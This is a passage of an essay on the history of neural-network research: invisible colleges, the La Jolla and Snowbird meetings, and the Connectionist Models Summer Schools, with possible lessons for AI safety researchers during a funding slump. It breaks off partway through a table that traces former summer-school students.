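# Meetings, summer schools and informal networks in neural-network research, and what they suggest for AI safety in a slump

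## Invisible colleges and the years when neural networks were out of favour

Artificial neural networks are computing systems made of many simple units joined by adjustable connections. Most of what people now call AI runs on them. For much of the period from 1969 to 2012, most computer scientists thought little of neural networks, and only a small minority kept working on them. These researchers kept in touch through a few invitation-only meetings, a summer school for graduate students, one open conference, some mailing lists and, from 2004, a Canadian research programme led by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Researchers in AI safety, who try to keep advanced AI systems from causing severe harm, could one day lose money, jobs and public interest in a similar way. The history of neural networks may suggest what would help them carry on.

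Two of the best-known venues were founded as neural networks were coming back into fashion, rather than during a slump. The Connectionist Models Summer School first met in 1986, and the conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS) began in 1987. They could therefore carry into the lean years after the mid-1990s only what people had formed there in better times, mostly relationships and habits.

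### Connectionism, symbolic AI and backpropagation

Connectionism is the study of intelligence through neural networks. As Olazaran (1991) explains in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, researchers train a connectionist system instead of writing rules for it to follow. They choose a representative sample of inputs with the right outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the connection strengths ("weights") whenever the system gets an answer wrong.

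Symbolic AI, the rival of connectionism, treats thinking as the manipulation of symbols according to rules, where each symbol stands for something definite. Its commercial form was the expert systems of the 1980s, which applied rules taken from human specialists. For connectionists, no single unit has to mean anything. *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), a history of the quarrel between the two camps, describes meaningful behaviour in a connectionist system as appearing only at the level of the whole network.

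The technical problem that dogged connectionism was that a simple unit cannot detect whether exactly one of its two inputs is 1, whatever its weights. Such a unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and fires if the total exceeds a threshold θ. Suppose each input is either 0 or 1, and the unit should fire only when exactly one of them is 1. Firing on (1, 0) requires w₁ > θ, and firing on (0, 1) requires w₂ > θ. Not firing on (0, 0) requires θ ≥ 0. But then w₁ + w₂ > 2θ ≥ θ, so the unit also fires on (1, 1).

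A middle layer of "hidden" units gets round this limitation, but it is then unclear which of the many weights caused a wrong output. Backpropagation works this out by starting from the error E at the output and going back through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus to find ∂E/∂w, the rate at which the error changes with each weight. Each weight then moves a small step in the direction that reduces the error (Δw = −η ∂E/∂w, where η sets the size of the step). Training repeats this over many examples.

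### What Price and Crane meant by an invisible college

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price gave the term "invisible college" its modern sense in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). Harvey (2012) reproduces the central passage in *Social Research Glossary*. Price thought that scientists in a specialty form unofficial groups of at most about a hundred people, roughly as many as can know one another personally. Members send one another drafts well before publication. They also travel a circuit of institutions, research centres and summer schools, working with a few colleagues at each stop, until after some years "everybody who is anybody has worked with everybody else in the same category". They are more loyal to the group than to the university that pays them.

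Price argued that science had grown so large, and published so many papers, that researchers needed a small circle of colleagues to keep up. Connectionists in the 1970s had nearly the opposite problem, since they were few and scattered. Small circles may help with both problems, but Price's argument covers only the first.

He also thought invisible colleges could do harm. *Beyond Invisible Colleges* (Chubin, 1985), a review of later research, quotes a warning that such groups build on their own success and gain power within science, so that fields and countries without a travelling circuit risk falling behind.

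The sociologist Diana Crane set out to check whether scientists in a research area formed social groups in any meaningful sense, or simply read each other's papers without any personal contact. In *How Scientists Communicate* (Crane, 1989), she recalls a small conference in Price's office at Yale, where he brought together several people who were starting to work on this question.

For a 1969 paper in the *American Sociological Review*, Crane mailed a questionnaire to scientists who had all published on one problem, asking about their various working relationships. The scientists named people outside the area as often as people inside it, which suggests they were not a closed group. When Crane traced indirect ties as well as direct ones, she found that a link to even one of the most productive scientists was enough to bring a less productive colleague into a single large network of communication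 and influence.

Crane's book *Invisible Colleges* (1972) drew on 102 authors in mathematics and 221 in rural sociology, and combined questionnaires with counts of publications and citations. A small share of the researchers produced a large share of the papers and new ideas. These few knew one another, and each tended to have a group of collaborators, so their contacts linked groups that would otherwise have had little to do with each other. They also did much of the recruiting. Weaker ties to other fields brought in ideas. Crane contrasted this kind of network with a "school", a circle of disciples round one leader, which shuts out criticism from elsewhere and may found its own journal to avoid hostile referees.

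Timing also mattered. Crane-Hervé and Lécuyer (1969), in *La diffusion des innovations scientifiques*, examined twenty-five years of publications on one problem in sociology. About a third of the innovations appeared early, when only 5 percent of the eventual authors had published on the problem.

Crane described all this as a life cycle, which the sociologist Coser (1975) summarised in *Two Methods in Search of a Substance*. First, important discoveries give researchers a model to work from and attract newcomers. A few very productive scientists then train students, set priorities and keep up informal contact, and both membership and publications grow fast. Later the founding ideas run out, membership falls, and those who stay turn to narrower problems, often with highly refined methods. Without new theoretical leads, the area fades.

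Crane herself called the model "highly speculative", since her data were limited and came from a single point in time while the model describes change over decades, though she added that later studies had mostly supported the book. In a review that Chubin quotes, the sociologist Warren Hagstrom pointed out that Crane's theory predicted S-shaped growth (slow, then fast, then levelling off), but that straight lines or plain exponential curves fitted most of her graphs just as well. He also complained that she said almost nothing about the ideas or personalities in the fields she studied. Harvey considers the reasoning circular, because the approach assumes that fast-growing science needs invisible colleges and then expects to find one wherever science grows fast.

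The finding that a few well-connected people hold scattered groups together seems much better supported than the claim that their contacts make a field grow.

### *Perceptrons* and the decline to the early 1980s

Connectionism had a prominent start. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the Mark I Perceptron, a machine for recognising images, with money from the US military. In *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh describes how the machine's crude 400-pixel camera fed a layer of 512 adjustable weights, which drove eight outputs. Rosenblatt was at first as well known as the men now remembered as the founders of AI.

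In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what machines with one layer of adjustable weights could and could not recognise. Their proofs were sound and showed severe limits, but they did not cover networks with more layers. Minsky and Papert judged intuitively that extending perceptrons to more layers would be sterile, and they described confirming or rejecting this judgment as a research problem. Many readers nonetheless took the book as a verdict on neural networks in general.

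Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969) probably did not start the decline. Cardon and colleagues counted publications in the Web of Science database and found that symbolic work had been gaining on connectionist work since the early 1960s. Olazaran also places the end of the controversy in the late 1960s, which would mean the book appeared when the dispute was nearly over.

Olazaran's account of how scientific disputes end comes from the sociology of science. Any experimental result can be read in more than one way, so a determined researcher can always keep arguing. In his view, a dispute closes when one side has gathered enough allies, resources and persuasive arguments that the other can no longer contest its reading. People recognise the winners' technical superiority only afterwards, so it cannot explain why they won. Teaching and further research then build on the winning view until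 it seems obvious, and the losers can either accept it or carry on in isolation from the active centres, hoping to reopen the question.

This is persuasive as a description of what happened to connectionists. According to Haigh, AI textbooks had dropped neural networks altogether by the time the subject entered mainstream computer science teaching in the 1980s. But it seems too strong as a full explanation. In 1969 there was no widely known way to train a network with hidden layers, and the computers of the day would have struggled to run one at a useful size. Those were real handicaps regardless of which side had the better allies.

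Olazaran's isolated losers were also cut off from the centre of the field, though that did not necessarily cut them off from each other. Work continued in places where AI's leaders had little influence. Haigh's column in Communications of the ACM cites the historian Aaron Mendon-Plasek, who sees pattern recognition as a largely separate research community, much of it in engineering schools. Psychologists and neuroscientists had their own reasons to be interested in brain-like models. Connectionist researchers in the 1970s were few and scattered, and Crane's few connecting people ought to matter most in roughly that situation.

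### The revival of 1982 to 1986 and the boom that followed

In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network in which every connection has the same strength in both directions. He showed that such a network has a quantity, similar to physical energy, that never rises as the units update one at a time. The network therefore settles into a stable state, and with suitable connection strengths the stable states serve as stored memories. Physicists already had the mathematics for such systems, and a number of them moved into the subject.

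The other half of the revival came largely from psychology. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published "Learning representations by back-propagating errors" in *Nature*. They were not the first to find the method, but their paper persuaded many readers that networks with hidden layers could learn useful things. Haigh places the revival mostly outside the elite AI community centred on MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. Hinton was then a young faculty member at Carnegie Mellon, but he soon left for Toronto, partly because he objected to American computer scientists' work on the Reagan administration's missile-defence programme.

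The boom in AI as a whole also peaked in 1986. Haigh reports that combined attendance at AI conferences was highest that year, then fell sharply and bottomed out only around 1999. The crowds had come for expert systems and left when the companies selling them failed to deliver. Neural networks were rising while the rest of AI declined, so attendance is a poor guide to how connectionists were doing in 1990, for example. It is a better guide to the job market for AI researchers as a whole. Haigh found no sign that established professors left in large numbers or that AI courses disappeared, but grants became harder to get, which hurt graduate students and postdocs.

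The boom in neural networks lasted until about 1993. At the University of Manchester in 1994, the professor who led the AI group told Haigh, then a student, that AI was mostly "thrashing around" with perhaps three islands of success, the most recent being neural networks. Bell Labs had been training networks to read handwritten digits since the mid-1980s. Its system went into commercial cheque-reading machines in 1996, but by then researchers had already begun to turn away from neural networks.

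### The second decline, from the mid-1990s to about 2007

Much of the attention shifted to two other methods. A support vector machine sorts examples into two classes by finding the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables and the probabilistic links between them, which a program can use to work out how new evidence should change each belief. Judea Pearl's 1988 book had made the case for Bayesian networks. Haigh quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who recalled that within a few years leading researchers from both the logical and the neural-network camps had gone over to probabilistic methods. Connectionism was therefore losing some of its own researchers as well as failing to persuade outsiders.

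The publication counts of Cardon and colleagues show connectionist work clearly overtaking symbolic work from the mid-1990s, just when connectionism was supposed to be in decline. These claims can both be true, because the graph compares neural networks with expert systems, logic programming and similar approaches, which had collapsed. Support vector machines and Bayesian networks were not among the search terms for either side. The search also covered all of science, so an engineer who used a small standard network to model a chemical process would count as a connectionist. After the mid-1990s, neural networks lost standing among the researchers who were developing new learning methods. This setback was less severe than that of the 1970s, when the subject had dropped out of AI almost entirely, but it was serious for a student who wanted to build a career on neural networks.

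Haigh names four groups that kept developing neural networks away from AI's traditional centres: Hinton's in Toronto, Yann LeCun's at New York University, Yoshua Bengio's in Montreal and Jürgen Schmidhuber's in Lugano.

### The return, 2007 to 2012

These researchers began to win back attention around 2007, the year of an unofficial workshop on "deep learning" (the training of networks with many layers). In 2009 Hinton took the approach to Microsoft for a summer project on speech recognition. According to the journalist Cade Metz, whose account Haigh repeats, a professor and two graduate students needed only months to match a system that the company had worked on for more than a decade.

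In October 2012, a result in the ImageNet competition, which tests how well programs label photographs, settled the matter for most people. Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever had entered a network now known as AlexNet. A computer-vision researcher who spoke to Cardon and colleagues remembered that the leading rival entries were within a point of one another and that the network's error rate was about ten points lower. He also recalled that someone in the hall asked LeCun whether these models were really so different from the ones he had invented in the 1980s, and LeCun answered that they were exactly the same.

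He was exaggerating, since AlexNet used newer techniques, graphics processors and far more training data than anyone had in the 1980s. Still, the exchange doesn't fit well with Crane's life cycle, in which an area fades because its ideas are used up and recovers only if someone supplies new ones. The central ideas of connectionism were still good in 1995, but making them work well required faster computers and more data. Until those arrived, the field needed people who still knew how to make the networks work and were willing to teach students.

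## Invitation-only meetings, from La Jolla in 1979 to the Snowbird workshop

In the late 1970s the researchers still working on neural networks barely knew one another. In an interview with Olazaran, the psychologist David Rumelhart listed half a dozen of them, including Kunihiko Fukushima and Shun-ichi Amari in Japan, Teuvo Kohonen in Finland and Stephen Grossberg in the United States. He recalled that they worked more or less alone, and that psychologists, engineers and neuroscientists hardly noticed them.

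A few small, closed meetings began to change this. The first was in 1979, three years before Hopfield's paper, so it is better evidence than the summer school or NIPS of what researchers can start while their subject is still out of favour.

### The La Jolla conference of 1979

Geoffrey Hinton and James Anderson organised the conference in La Jolla, home to the University of California's San Diego campus (UCSD). Both had kept working on neural networks through the 1970s. Anderson, in the US, studied associative memory, in which a fragment of a memory brings back the whole. Hinton, in Britain, worked on vision. Anderson told Olazaran that people "were really doing the same thing, but they didn't know it". He and Hinton wanted a small, informal meeting where these people could learn about each other's work. It is unclear who paid for it.

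The guests came from several fields. Rumelhart and James McClelland were psychologists, Kohonen was an engineer, and Jerome Feldman and Scott Fahlman were computer scientists. Terry Sejnowski came from physics and had written his doctoral thesis with Hopfield. In an interview for AIhub's *What is AI?* (2022), he said that La Jolla was his first workshop on neural networks and that he met Hinton there. As far as he remembered, Grossberg was not there.

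Feldman nearly missed the meeting too. By his own account, the San Diego researchers hesitated to invite him because they knew him as a very traditional computer scientist. He and Fahlman worked on something close to semantic networks, a method from symbolic AI in which each node stands for one concept and each link for a relationship. A link meaning "is a" might join "Clyde" to "elephant", so that facts stored about elephants also apply to Clyde. If the "elephant" node fails, the system loses the whole concept. Hinton favoured networks that spread each concept over many units, so that losing one unit does little harm.

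In the 1960s these had been rival programmes. In 1968, a year before *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky published a collection that included an early semantic network. Rumelhart taught courses on both books and followed the 1968 collection in his own research. At La Jolla, the two groups found that they both stored knowledge in connections and wanted many simple processors to work at once.

Hinton and Anderson published the papers, along with a few extra contributions, as *Parallel Models of Associative Memory* (1981). In their introduction they contrasted these models with an ordinary computer, where a single processor fetches items one at a time from a passive memory and so cannot use a large amount of knowledge at once. The models in the book learn by forming new connections or changing the strength of existing ones. Olazaran points out that the phrase about new connections referred to semantic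 networks, so the definition covered both groups.

Sejnowski's chapter, on "skeleton filters", came from his thesis. In his model, only a small subset of neurons is above its firing threshold at any moment, and this subset acts as a simple linear filter on the incoming signals. A different subset acts as a different filter, so one network can do the work of many. Probably no journal in 1981 had regular readers interested in both this model and Clyde the elephant.

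### The yearly meetings of 1981 to 1984

Feldman thought that the La Jolla conference of 1979 had brought people together but mattered less than the four or so meetings that followed, where he believed the connectionist movement took shape. A group on "parallel distributed processing" (PDP), in which Rumelhart became a leading figure, formed at UCSD in 1981. Until 1984, its members also met about once a year with a few outsiders such as Feldman, who called the participants a "revolutionary cell". He told Olazaran that these meetings were very tough but supportive, and that most participants would rank them among the most fruitful of their careers.

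The PDP group eventually had sixteen members, including the linguist Jeffrey Elman, Michael Jordan, and Francis Crick, who had helped discover the structure of DNA. Several of the psychologists had come over from symbolic AI. Donald Norman had argued in the 1970s that human memory must work from partial descriptions and cope with errors and missing information, but critics complained that nobody knew how to build such a system. He found a working mechanism in neural networks. Psychologists like him also helped neural-network researchers reach an audience in the fields that had dismissed them.

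By 1985 the journal *Cognitive Science* had asked for a special issue on connectionism, and in 1986 the group published two volumes of its work. Members of the group also made much of the technical progress, including the work on backpropagation. Olazaran avoids claiming that the organisation caused the innovations, and Feldman was not a neutral judge of the meetings, since he had enjoyed them. But the Boltzmann machine is a fairly direct link, because Hinton and Sejnowski, who developed it together, had met at La Jolla. It is a relative of Hopfield's network in which units switch on and off partly at random, and it came with a rule for training hidden units. Hinton and Sejnowski might have met elsewhere, but in 1979 there were few other places where they could have.

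### Caltech, France and the meeting of 1986

A second circle, with more physicists and engineers, formed around Hopfield's model. Fesenmaier's *How Caltech Launched a Leading AI Conference* describes a workshop that the electrical engineer Yaser Abu-Mostafa organised at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), where Hopfield was a professor. The 75 attendees wanted to work out what the model could do. Fesenmaier dates the workshop to 1982, which may be a little early, since Abu-Mostafa finished his doctorate only in 1983. Two more years of small gatherings followed.

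Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, was also interested. Hopfield was a senior scientist there as well, and a former junior colleague recalls in Fair Observer (2024) that the laboratory held a series of lectures and a "Hopfield network day" in 1985. Hopfield's networks were of practical interest to the company because they are easy to turn into circuits. If the inputs are voltages Vⱼ and each weight is a resistor with conductance Gᵢⱼ, the current into unit i is roughly Σⱼ GᵢⱼVⱼ, so the circuit computes the whole weighted sum at once. *Neural Network Chips and Applications*, a talk from October 1986, described several chips that Bell Labs researchers had built on this principle at Holmdel, New Jersey. One was a 22 × 22 array of thin-film resistors, and another had 54 × 54 programmable connections. Bell Labs could justify spending money on neural networks without deciding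 whether they were the right approach to AI.

In France, Yann LeCun had to find his way into the community from outside. He told Mitchell on *Machine Learning*, a podcast on the history of the field, that as an engineering student he had read the transcript of a debate in which Seymour Papert, co-author of *Perceptrons*, praised the perceptron's ability to learn. LeCun went to the library around 1980 and found that almost everyone outside Japan had stopped working on such machines. His doctoral adviser knew nothing about the subject but agreed to sign the papers.

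A small French group that studied "automata networks", meaning networks of very simple machines, told LeCun about the few people abroad who were taking up neural networks again. Of these, he most wanted to meet Sejnowski and Hinton, and he met each of them at a meeting in France, Sejnowski early in 1985 and Hinton late that year. By then LeCun had published his own method for training hidden layers, which passed target values back through the network, whereas backpropagation passes back gradients. The paper was in French, but Hinton could follow the mathematics, and he noticed LeCun because the method resembled his own unpublished work. LeCun remembers that the two of them could finish each other's sentences. Their conversation seems to have led Hinton to invite him to the first summer school in 1986 and then to take him on as a postdoc in Toronto in 1987.

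Accounts of the next large meeting disagree. According to Fesenmaier, Abu-Mostafa's former adviser Demetri Psaltis and Bell Labs hosted about 150 scientists in Santa Barbara, California, in 1986. But there was certainly a conference at the Utah ski resort of Snowbird from 13 to 16 April that year. The American Institute of Physics published its 445-page proceedings, *Neural networks for computing, Snowbird, UT, 1986*, edited by John Denker (1986). LeCun also thinks that the Snowbird series began in 1986. If there was only one big meeting that year, it was at Snowbird. Santa Barbara may have hosted an earlier one, perhaps in 1985, which somebody later confused with Snowbird. In that case the figure of 150 could belong to either meeting.

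### How the Snowbird workshop ran

LeCun first went to Snowbird in 1987. He told Mitchell that the yearly workshop was mostly the work of Larry Jackel, who became LeCun's boss when LeCun joined Bell Labs in October 1988. Jackel ran a department there that LeCun's website calls the Adaptive Systems Research Department. Jackel also had advisers who could suggest guests. Michael Jordan was one of these advisers, though LeCun is not sure whether Jordan was formally on a committee.

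The host department was doing some of the most practical work in the field. When LeCun arrived, it had several thousand images of handwritten digits from postal codes, a huge collection at the time, and it gave him a large computer. Within two months his network had beaten every earlier result on those images. Jackel, who chose the guests, ran a research group and so had good reason to know who was producing results.

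In The Transmitter's *The origins of COSYNE*, a neuroscientist whose first conference was Snowbird in 1988 recalls an intense meeting where many of the most engaging discussions continued on the chair lifts. The guests included LeCun, Hinton, Sejnowski, Hopfield and the physicist Sara Solla, and most had trained in physics, computer science or engineering. A chair lift seats two or three people together for several minutes, which must have helped newcomers who were too shy to ask someone like Hopfield for a meeting.

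Snowbird stayed invitation-only after some of the same people started NIPS, an open offshoot that drew around 600 people to its first meeting in November 1987. Jackel also helped with NIPS, as its liaison to physicists, according to Caltech's *The first NIPS (now NeurIPS)*. Because finished papers could go to NIPS, the workshop could concentrate on work in progress.

Later meetings that claimed Snowbird as a model give some idea of what its regulars valued. When the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) began in 2013, it set up a workshop track to continue the Snowbird tradition. ICLR's *Call for Papers* asked for two or three pages on very recent results, promised only light review and left authors free to publish the work elsewhere. The Learning Workshop, a present-day gathering, also traces its descent to Snowbird. The invitation to its *4th Annual Gathering* asks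 speakers to avoid published work and talk about problems that might be solved in the next two to four years, and everything said there is off the record. These examples don't prove how Jackel ran Snowbird in 1988, but both organisers evidently thought people went there to hear about unfinished research. Members of Price's invisible colleges shared unfinished work too, by passing round drafts.

### How Bayesian networks came to Snowbird

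Probably in the early 1990s, Jordan recommended inviting researchers on Bayesian networks, including David Heckerman and David Spiegelhalter, to teach their methods to the neural-network group.

A Bayesian network breaks a complicated set of probabilities into small pieces. For variables x₁ to xₙ, it assumes that

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ),

where the "parents" of a variable are those with arrows pointing to it in the diagram. Take a network with a single arrow from flu to fever. Suppose that 5 percent of patients have flu, that 90 percent of those with flu have a fever, and that 10 percent of the others do. Then a patient with a fever has flu with probability (0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1), or about 32 percent. Large networks work on the same principle, but with many variables the sums become difficult, and much of the early research was about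 doing them efficiently.

As LeCun tells it, the people who built Bayesian networks had mostly put in the structure and the numbers by hand, whereas neural-network researchers were used to training theirs. The obvious combination was a Bayesian network that could learn. Learning can be as simple as counting what share of flu patients had a fever if the data record every variable, but it is much harder if some variables are hidden. One answer was variational inference, which replaces a probability distribution that is too hard to compute with the closest match from a simpler family. LeCun said he distinctly remembers the two communities colliding at Snowbird.

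He found the methods interesting but thought them a tangent. The Bayesian networks that researchers could train were shallow and did not learn their own representations of the data, which was what he cared about. Many of his colleagues disagreed. The turn to Bayesian networks and support vector machines made neural networks, in LeCun's words, "the topic of mockery". Vladimir Vapnik, Corinna Cortes, Isabelle Guyon and Bernhard Boser, who wrote the first papers on support vector machines, all worked in LeCun's own group at Bell Labs.

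LeCun blames the change on a preference for methods with a tidy theory over methods that worked better. He was on the losing side, and his account probably understates how hard neural networks were for other people to train in 1995. He may also give the workshop too much credit. Estimating probabilities from data is ordinary statistics, Pearl's book was already in print, and researchers who never went to Snowbird also took up Bayesian networks. The workshop most likely sped up the change by putting the best teachers of the new methods in front of the people best placed to extend them.

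Jackel and his advisers also used their control of the guest list to bring in outsiders with a competing approach, which counts against the common worry that people at invitation-only meetings hear only from those who already agree with them. Inviting the outsiders was good for machine learning and for many of the people at the workshop, but bad for neural networks. An organiser whose main aim was to keep neural networks alive might have been tempted to leave Heckerman off the list. That would have protected the group's numbers for a while, but it would have cut members off from some of the best new work of the decade.

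### Who got in, and the case for keeping the door closed

Getting into any of these meetings depended on knowing someone. Feldman was an established computer scientist in 1979 but was nearly not invited. LeCun had no connections at first and made them through a French group working on a neighbouring subject. By the time he first went to Snowbird in 1987, he knew Hinton, Sejnowski and Jordan. Students and other beginners could get in, as the neuroscientist who went in 1988 did, but an equally able student whose professors knew nobody in the circle might never have heard of the workshop. It is hard to tell how many such people there were, because they leave few traces.

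The clearest argument for accepting this drawback comes from a meeting that copied Snowbird. By the mid-1990s the neuroscientist quoted in The Transmitter felt that NIPS no longer had much room for neuroscience, and in 1996 launched a small, invitation-only meeting at another ski resort, Jackson Hole in Wyoming, to get theorists and experimentalists talking. Equations were the main obstacle. The organiser guessed that theorists would tolerate unfamiliar jargon more readily than experimentalists would, so gave experimentalists more of the talks. Organisers who pick the guests can control the mix in this way, whereas at an open conference the larger or more confident group tends to set the language.

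Outsiders heard about the meetings and asked for one they could attend, so in 2004 the group started an open conference, COSYNE, with 200 participants. It now draws more than 1,000, and the organisers still limit its size so that everyone can follow the same talks in one room. The open conference was also riskier to organise. A hotel in Salt Lake City wanted a guarantee of enough room bookings, and the neuroscientist signed without realising that a poor turnout could have meant a personal bill of up to $100,000. A meeting of 75 people on a university campus is much easier to organise, especially for researchers without an institution to support them.

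### The end of the workshop

AT&T, Snowbird's first patron, split itself up in 1996 and divided Bell Labs, and LeCun's group lost the engineers who had turned its neural networks into products. LeCun became a department head, stopped working on neural networks and spent about five years compressing scanned documents for the internet.

At some point the workshop changed its subject from neural networks to learning in general, which fits what its guests were working on by then. ICLR's call for papers for 2013 refers to "the former Snowbird Learning Workshop", so the workshop had ended by then, but the call gives no reason. Bengio and LeCun explained in *International Conference on Learning Representations 2013* that they were founding ICLR because researchers who wanted machines to learn their own representations had no common venue. LeCun had found that same subject missing from Bayesian networks.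 There were now enough neural-network researchers to hold their own open conference, so the old workshop may have seemed less necessary. Money could also have played a part, since lift tickets at Snowbird did not get cheaper, and COSYNE gave up its ski resorts partly because they had become too expensive.

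## The Connectionist Models Summer Schools, 1986 to 1993

In the mid-1980s, graduate students whose professors knew nobody in neural networks had little chance of being invited to Snowbird. Hinton, Sejnowski and David Touretzky, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, started the Connectionist Models Summer School in 1986 partly for such students. In the foreword to *Connectionist Models* (Touretzky, Elman and colleagues, 1991), the proceedings of the 1990 school, the organisers recalled that one of their first goals had been to help promising students at institutions with few faculty in the field.

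### Four schools in seven years

The fullest account of the first school is a letter Touretzky wrote in June 1987 to ask John McCarthy for funding. McCarthy, one of the founders of symbolic AI, handed out workshop grants for the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), and he kept the letter in a file titled *Workshop proposals* (McCarthy, 1987). According to Touretzky, the 1986 school lasted nine days and cost a little under $30,000, which the Sloan Foundation paid. Nearly 150 people applied for the 40 places. There were 16 tutors and guest lecturers, or one for every two or three students.

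For the second school, Touretzky had a tentative promise of $10,000 from the US Air Force's research office. He asked AAAI for another $10,000, the most McCarthy would give to any one workshop. After three weeks without a reply he sent a reminder, and McCarthy accepted the proposal the same day. One of McCarthy's priorities was to support meetings that would not otherwise take place, and he was willing to help fund this one whatever he thought of connectionism.

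| School | Place and length | Students | Faculty | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Carnegie Mellon, nine days | 40 | 16 | Sloan Foundation |
| 1988 | Carnegie Mellon, ten days | 50 (planned) | 18 (planned) | Sloan Foundation, AAAI, US Air Force |
| 1990 | UCSD | Unknown | 26 | UCSD, US Navy, McDonnell-Pew and MacArthur foundations |
| 1993 | University of Colorado, Boulder, 12 days | 50 to 65 (planned) | About 20 (planned) | AAAI, Siemens, National Science Foundation |

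Touretzky also organised the 1988 school, with Hinton and Sejnowski as advisers. The third school moved to San Diego because Sejnowski was moving there, and Jeffrey Elman of the PDP group volunteered to run it. Nine of its 26 teachers worked at UCSD.

The number of students who attended in 1990 is hard to determine. The proceedings list 65 "accepted students", but everyone on the list is an author of a paper in the book, and six of them, including Hinton and Rumelhart, taught at the school. Others are senior co-authors who may not have attended. The list also omits any student whose paper did not get into the book.

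The organisers of the 1993 school planned to accept about 50 students, according to the call for applications in the email newsletter Neuron Digest (1993). A National Science Foundation grant abstract on Grantome, a database of research grants, gives a figure of 65. The grant may have paid for the extra places.

### LeCun at the first school

LeCun was a doctoral student in Paris when Hinton invited him to the 1986 school. When he arrived, James McClelland was handing out photocopied chapters of the PDP group's two volumes, which were not yet in print. LeCun told Mitchell that people there were talking about backpropagation. The *Nature* paper on it did not come out until that October.

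Hinton gave LeCun, who was still a student, a slot to present a thesis chapter on his own method for training hidden layers. The audience would have included Rumelhart, who was on the faculty and had helped develop the method that the photocopies described.

LeCun also met Michael Jordan, and they quickly became friends, partly because LeCun's English was terrible and Jordan spoke French. Jordan later advised on the guest list at Snowbird, where he and LeCun took different sides in the argument over Bayesian networks.

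LeCun thinks of the 1986 school as the real start of the connectionist community, probably because he was a student in Paris and wasn't part of the community before then. Feldman credited the small meetings of 1981 to 1984, but he had attended them and already knew the people who mattered.

The photocopies gave the students a head start of a few months at most, since the PDP volumes soon sold widely. Knowing whom to ask was probably more useful. In 1986 a student whose network failed to learn often could not tell whether the idea was wrong, the program had a bug or the weight updates were too large. Published papers were little help here, but someone who had trained a dozen networks could often guess the cause.

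### How the schools worked

Touretzky told McCarthy that the organisers were looking for people who had already begun working on neural networks but were isolated. By 1988 they were asking applicants for a curriculum vitae and one relevant paper, technical report or research proposal (Touretzky, Neuron Digest, 1988). Anyone who had finished a doctorate was ineligible. In 1993 applicants also had to supply a statement of purpose, their grades in relevant courses with the instructors' names, and two letters of recommendation.

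These requirements made it easier to choose good students, but did not obviously favour isolated ones. A student in a department without connectionists would have had no relevant courses to list, and a letter from a professor outside the field would have counted for less than one from Rumelhart.

Money was less of a barrier. The 1988 and 1993 schools charged no tuition. In 1988 students stayed free in a dormitory but paid for their meals and most of their travel. In 1993 the organisers expected room and board to cost about $300 and hoped to cover it for every student they accepted, regardless of financial need.

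At the first school, tutors lectured in the mornings and led small discussion groups in the afternoons. The evenings were for demonstrations. Some students also did research on the university's computers. The teachers came from many fields. In 1986 they included the philosopher Patricia Churchland and the Bell Labs physicist David Tank, and in 1990 the linguist George Lakoff and the chip designer Carver Mead.

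After the 1988 school, the organisers learned that the students had been holding extra sessions in their rooms after dinner, sometimes until well past midnight. Nobody had planned them, but they depended on choices the organisers had made. The students shared a dormitory for ten days, were at a similar stage, and had enough background to follow one another's work. At a three-day conference, people with their own hotel rooms and colleagues from home have less reason to stay up talking to strangers.

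The 1990 school was more like a workshop and less like a course than the earlier ones. Faculty at the earlier schools had enjoyed the workshop parts most, but Touretzky and colleagues attributed the change to the students, who were already doing their own research. That would be a natural result of choosing applicants by their papers. Students who needed the basics had less to gain from such a school, even though they were probably the most isolated.

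The organisers also edited the students' papers for publication. In 1990 they assigned each student to one of four editors (Touretzky, Elman, Sejnowski or Hinton), based on a draft or what they knew of the student's interests. The students then revised their papers in response to detailed comments. Morgan Kaufmann also assured buyers in its advertisement, *Connectionist Models Summer School Proceedings* (1991), that the editors had chosen rigorously from both student and faculty entries. The book had forty papers, or about ten per editor, and a student from Edinburgh or Munich might get more useful criticism from an editor than from anyone at home.

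One of the papers, by Conrad Galland of Toronto's physics department and Hinton, gives an idea of the level. It is about a version of the Boltzmann machine in which units take steady, graded values instead of switching on and off at random. The network settles twice, first with both the input and the correct output held fixed, and then with only the input fixed. Each weight then changes by

Δwᵢⱼ = ε(yᵢ⁺yⱼ⁺ − yᵢ⁻yⱼ⁻),

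where yᵢ and yⱼ are the activities of the two units that the connection joins, + and − mark the first and second settling, and ε sets the size of the step. If two units are both more active when the correct answer is present, the connection between them grows stronger.

The rule uses only information available at the two ends of a connection, so it is easier to imagine in a brain than backpropagation. But the proof that it works assumes that every connection has the same strength in both directions, and neuroscientists had no evidence of this symmetry. Galland and Hinton tried networks with only one-way connections. The rule still worked in practice, as long as there were plenty of indirect routes back from the receiving unit to the sending one, and they argued that the relative error should shrink as networks grew. This was already professional research, and Galland had Hinton nearby in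 Toronto, so he was hardly one of the isolated students the organisers had set out to help.

### Where the students went

A group photograph that Rutgers (1995) put online is the best guide to who attended in 1986. Its caption doesn't give the event or the year, but eight of the people it names were tutors at the first school. It also names LeCun, Jordan and 21 others, about half the number of students.

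The table follows seven of these 21, plus five people who were sole or first author of a paper in the 1990 volume and so probably attended.

| Person | School | Around 2000 | Around 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | 1986 | AT&T Labs, document compression | New York University, neural networks |
| Michael Jordan | 1986 | Berkeley, probabilistic models | Berkeley, statistics and machine learning |
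| David Plaut | 1986 | Carnegie Mellon, neural-network models of reading | Carnegie Mellon, the same |
| Bart Selman | 1986 | Cornell, logic and search | Cornell, the same |
| James Hendler | 1986 | US defence research agency, on leave from Maryland, web data | Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, web data |
| Stanislas Dehaene | 1986 | French medical research institute, brain imaging | Collège de France, cognitive neuroscience |
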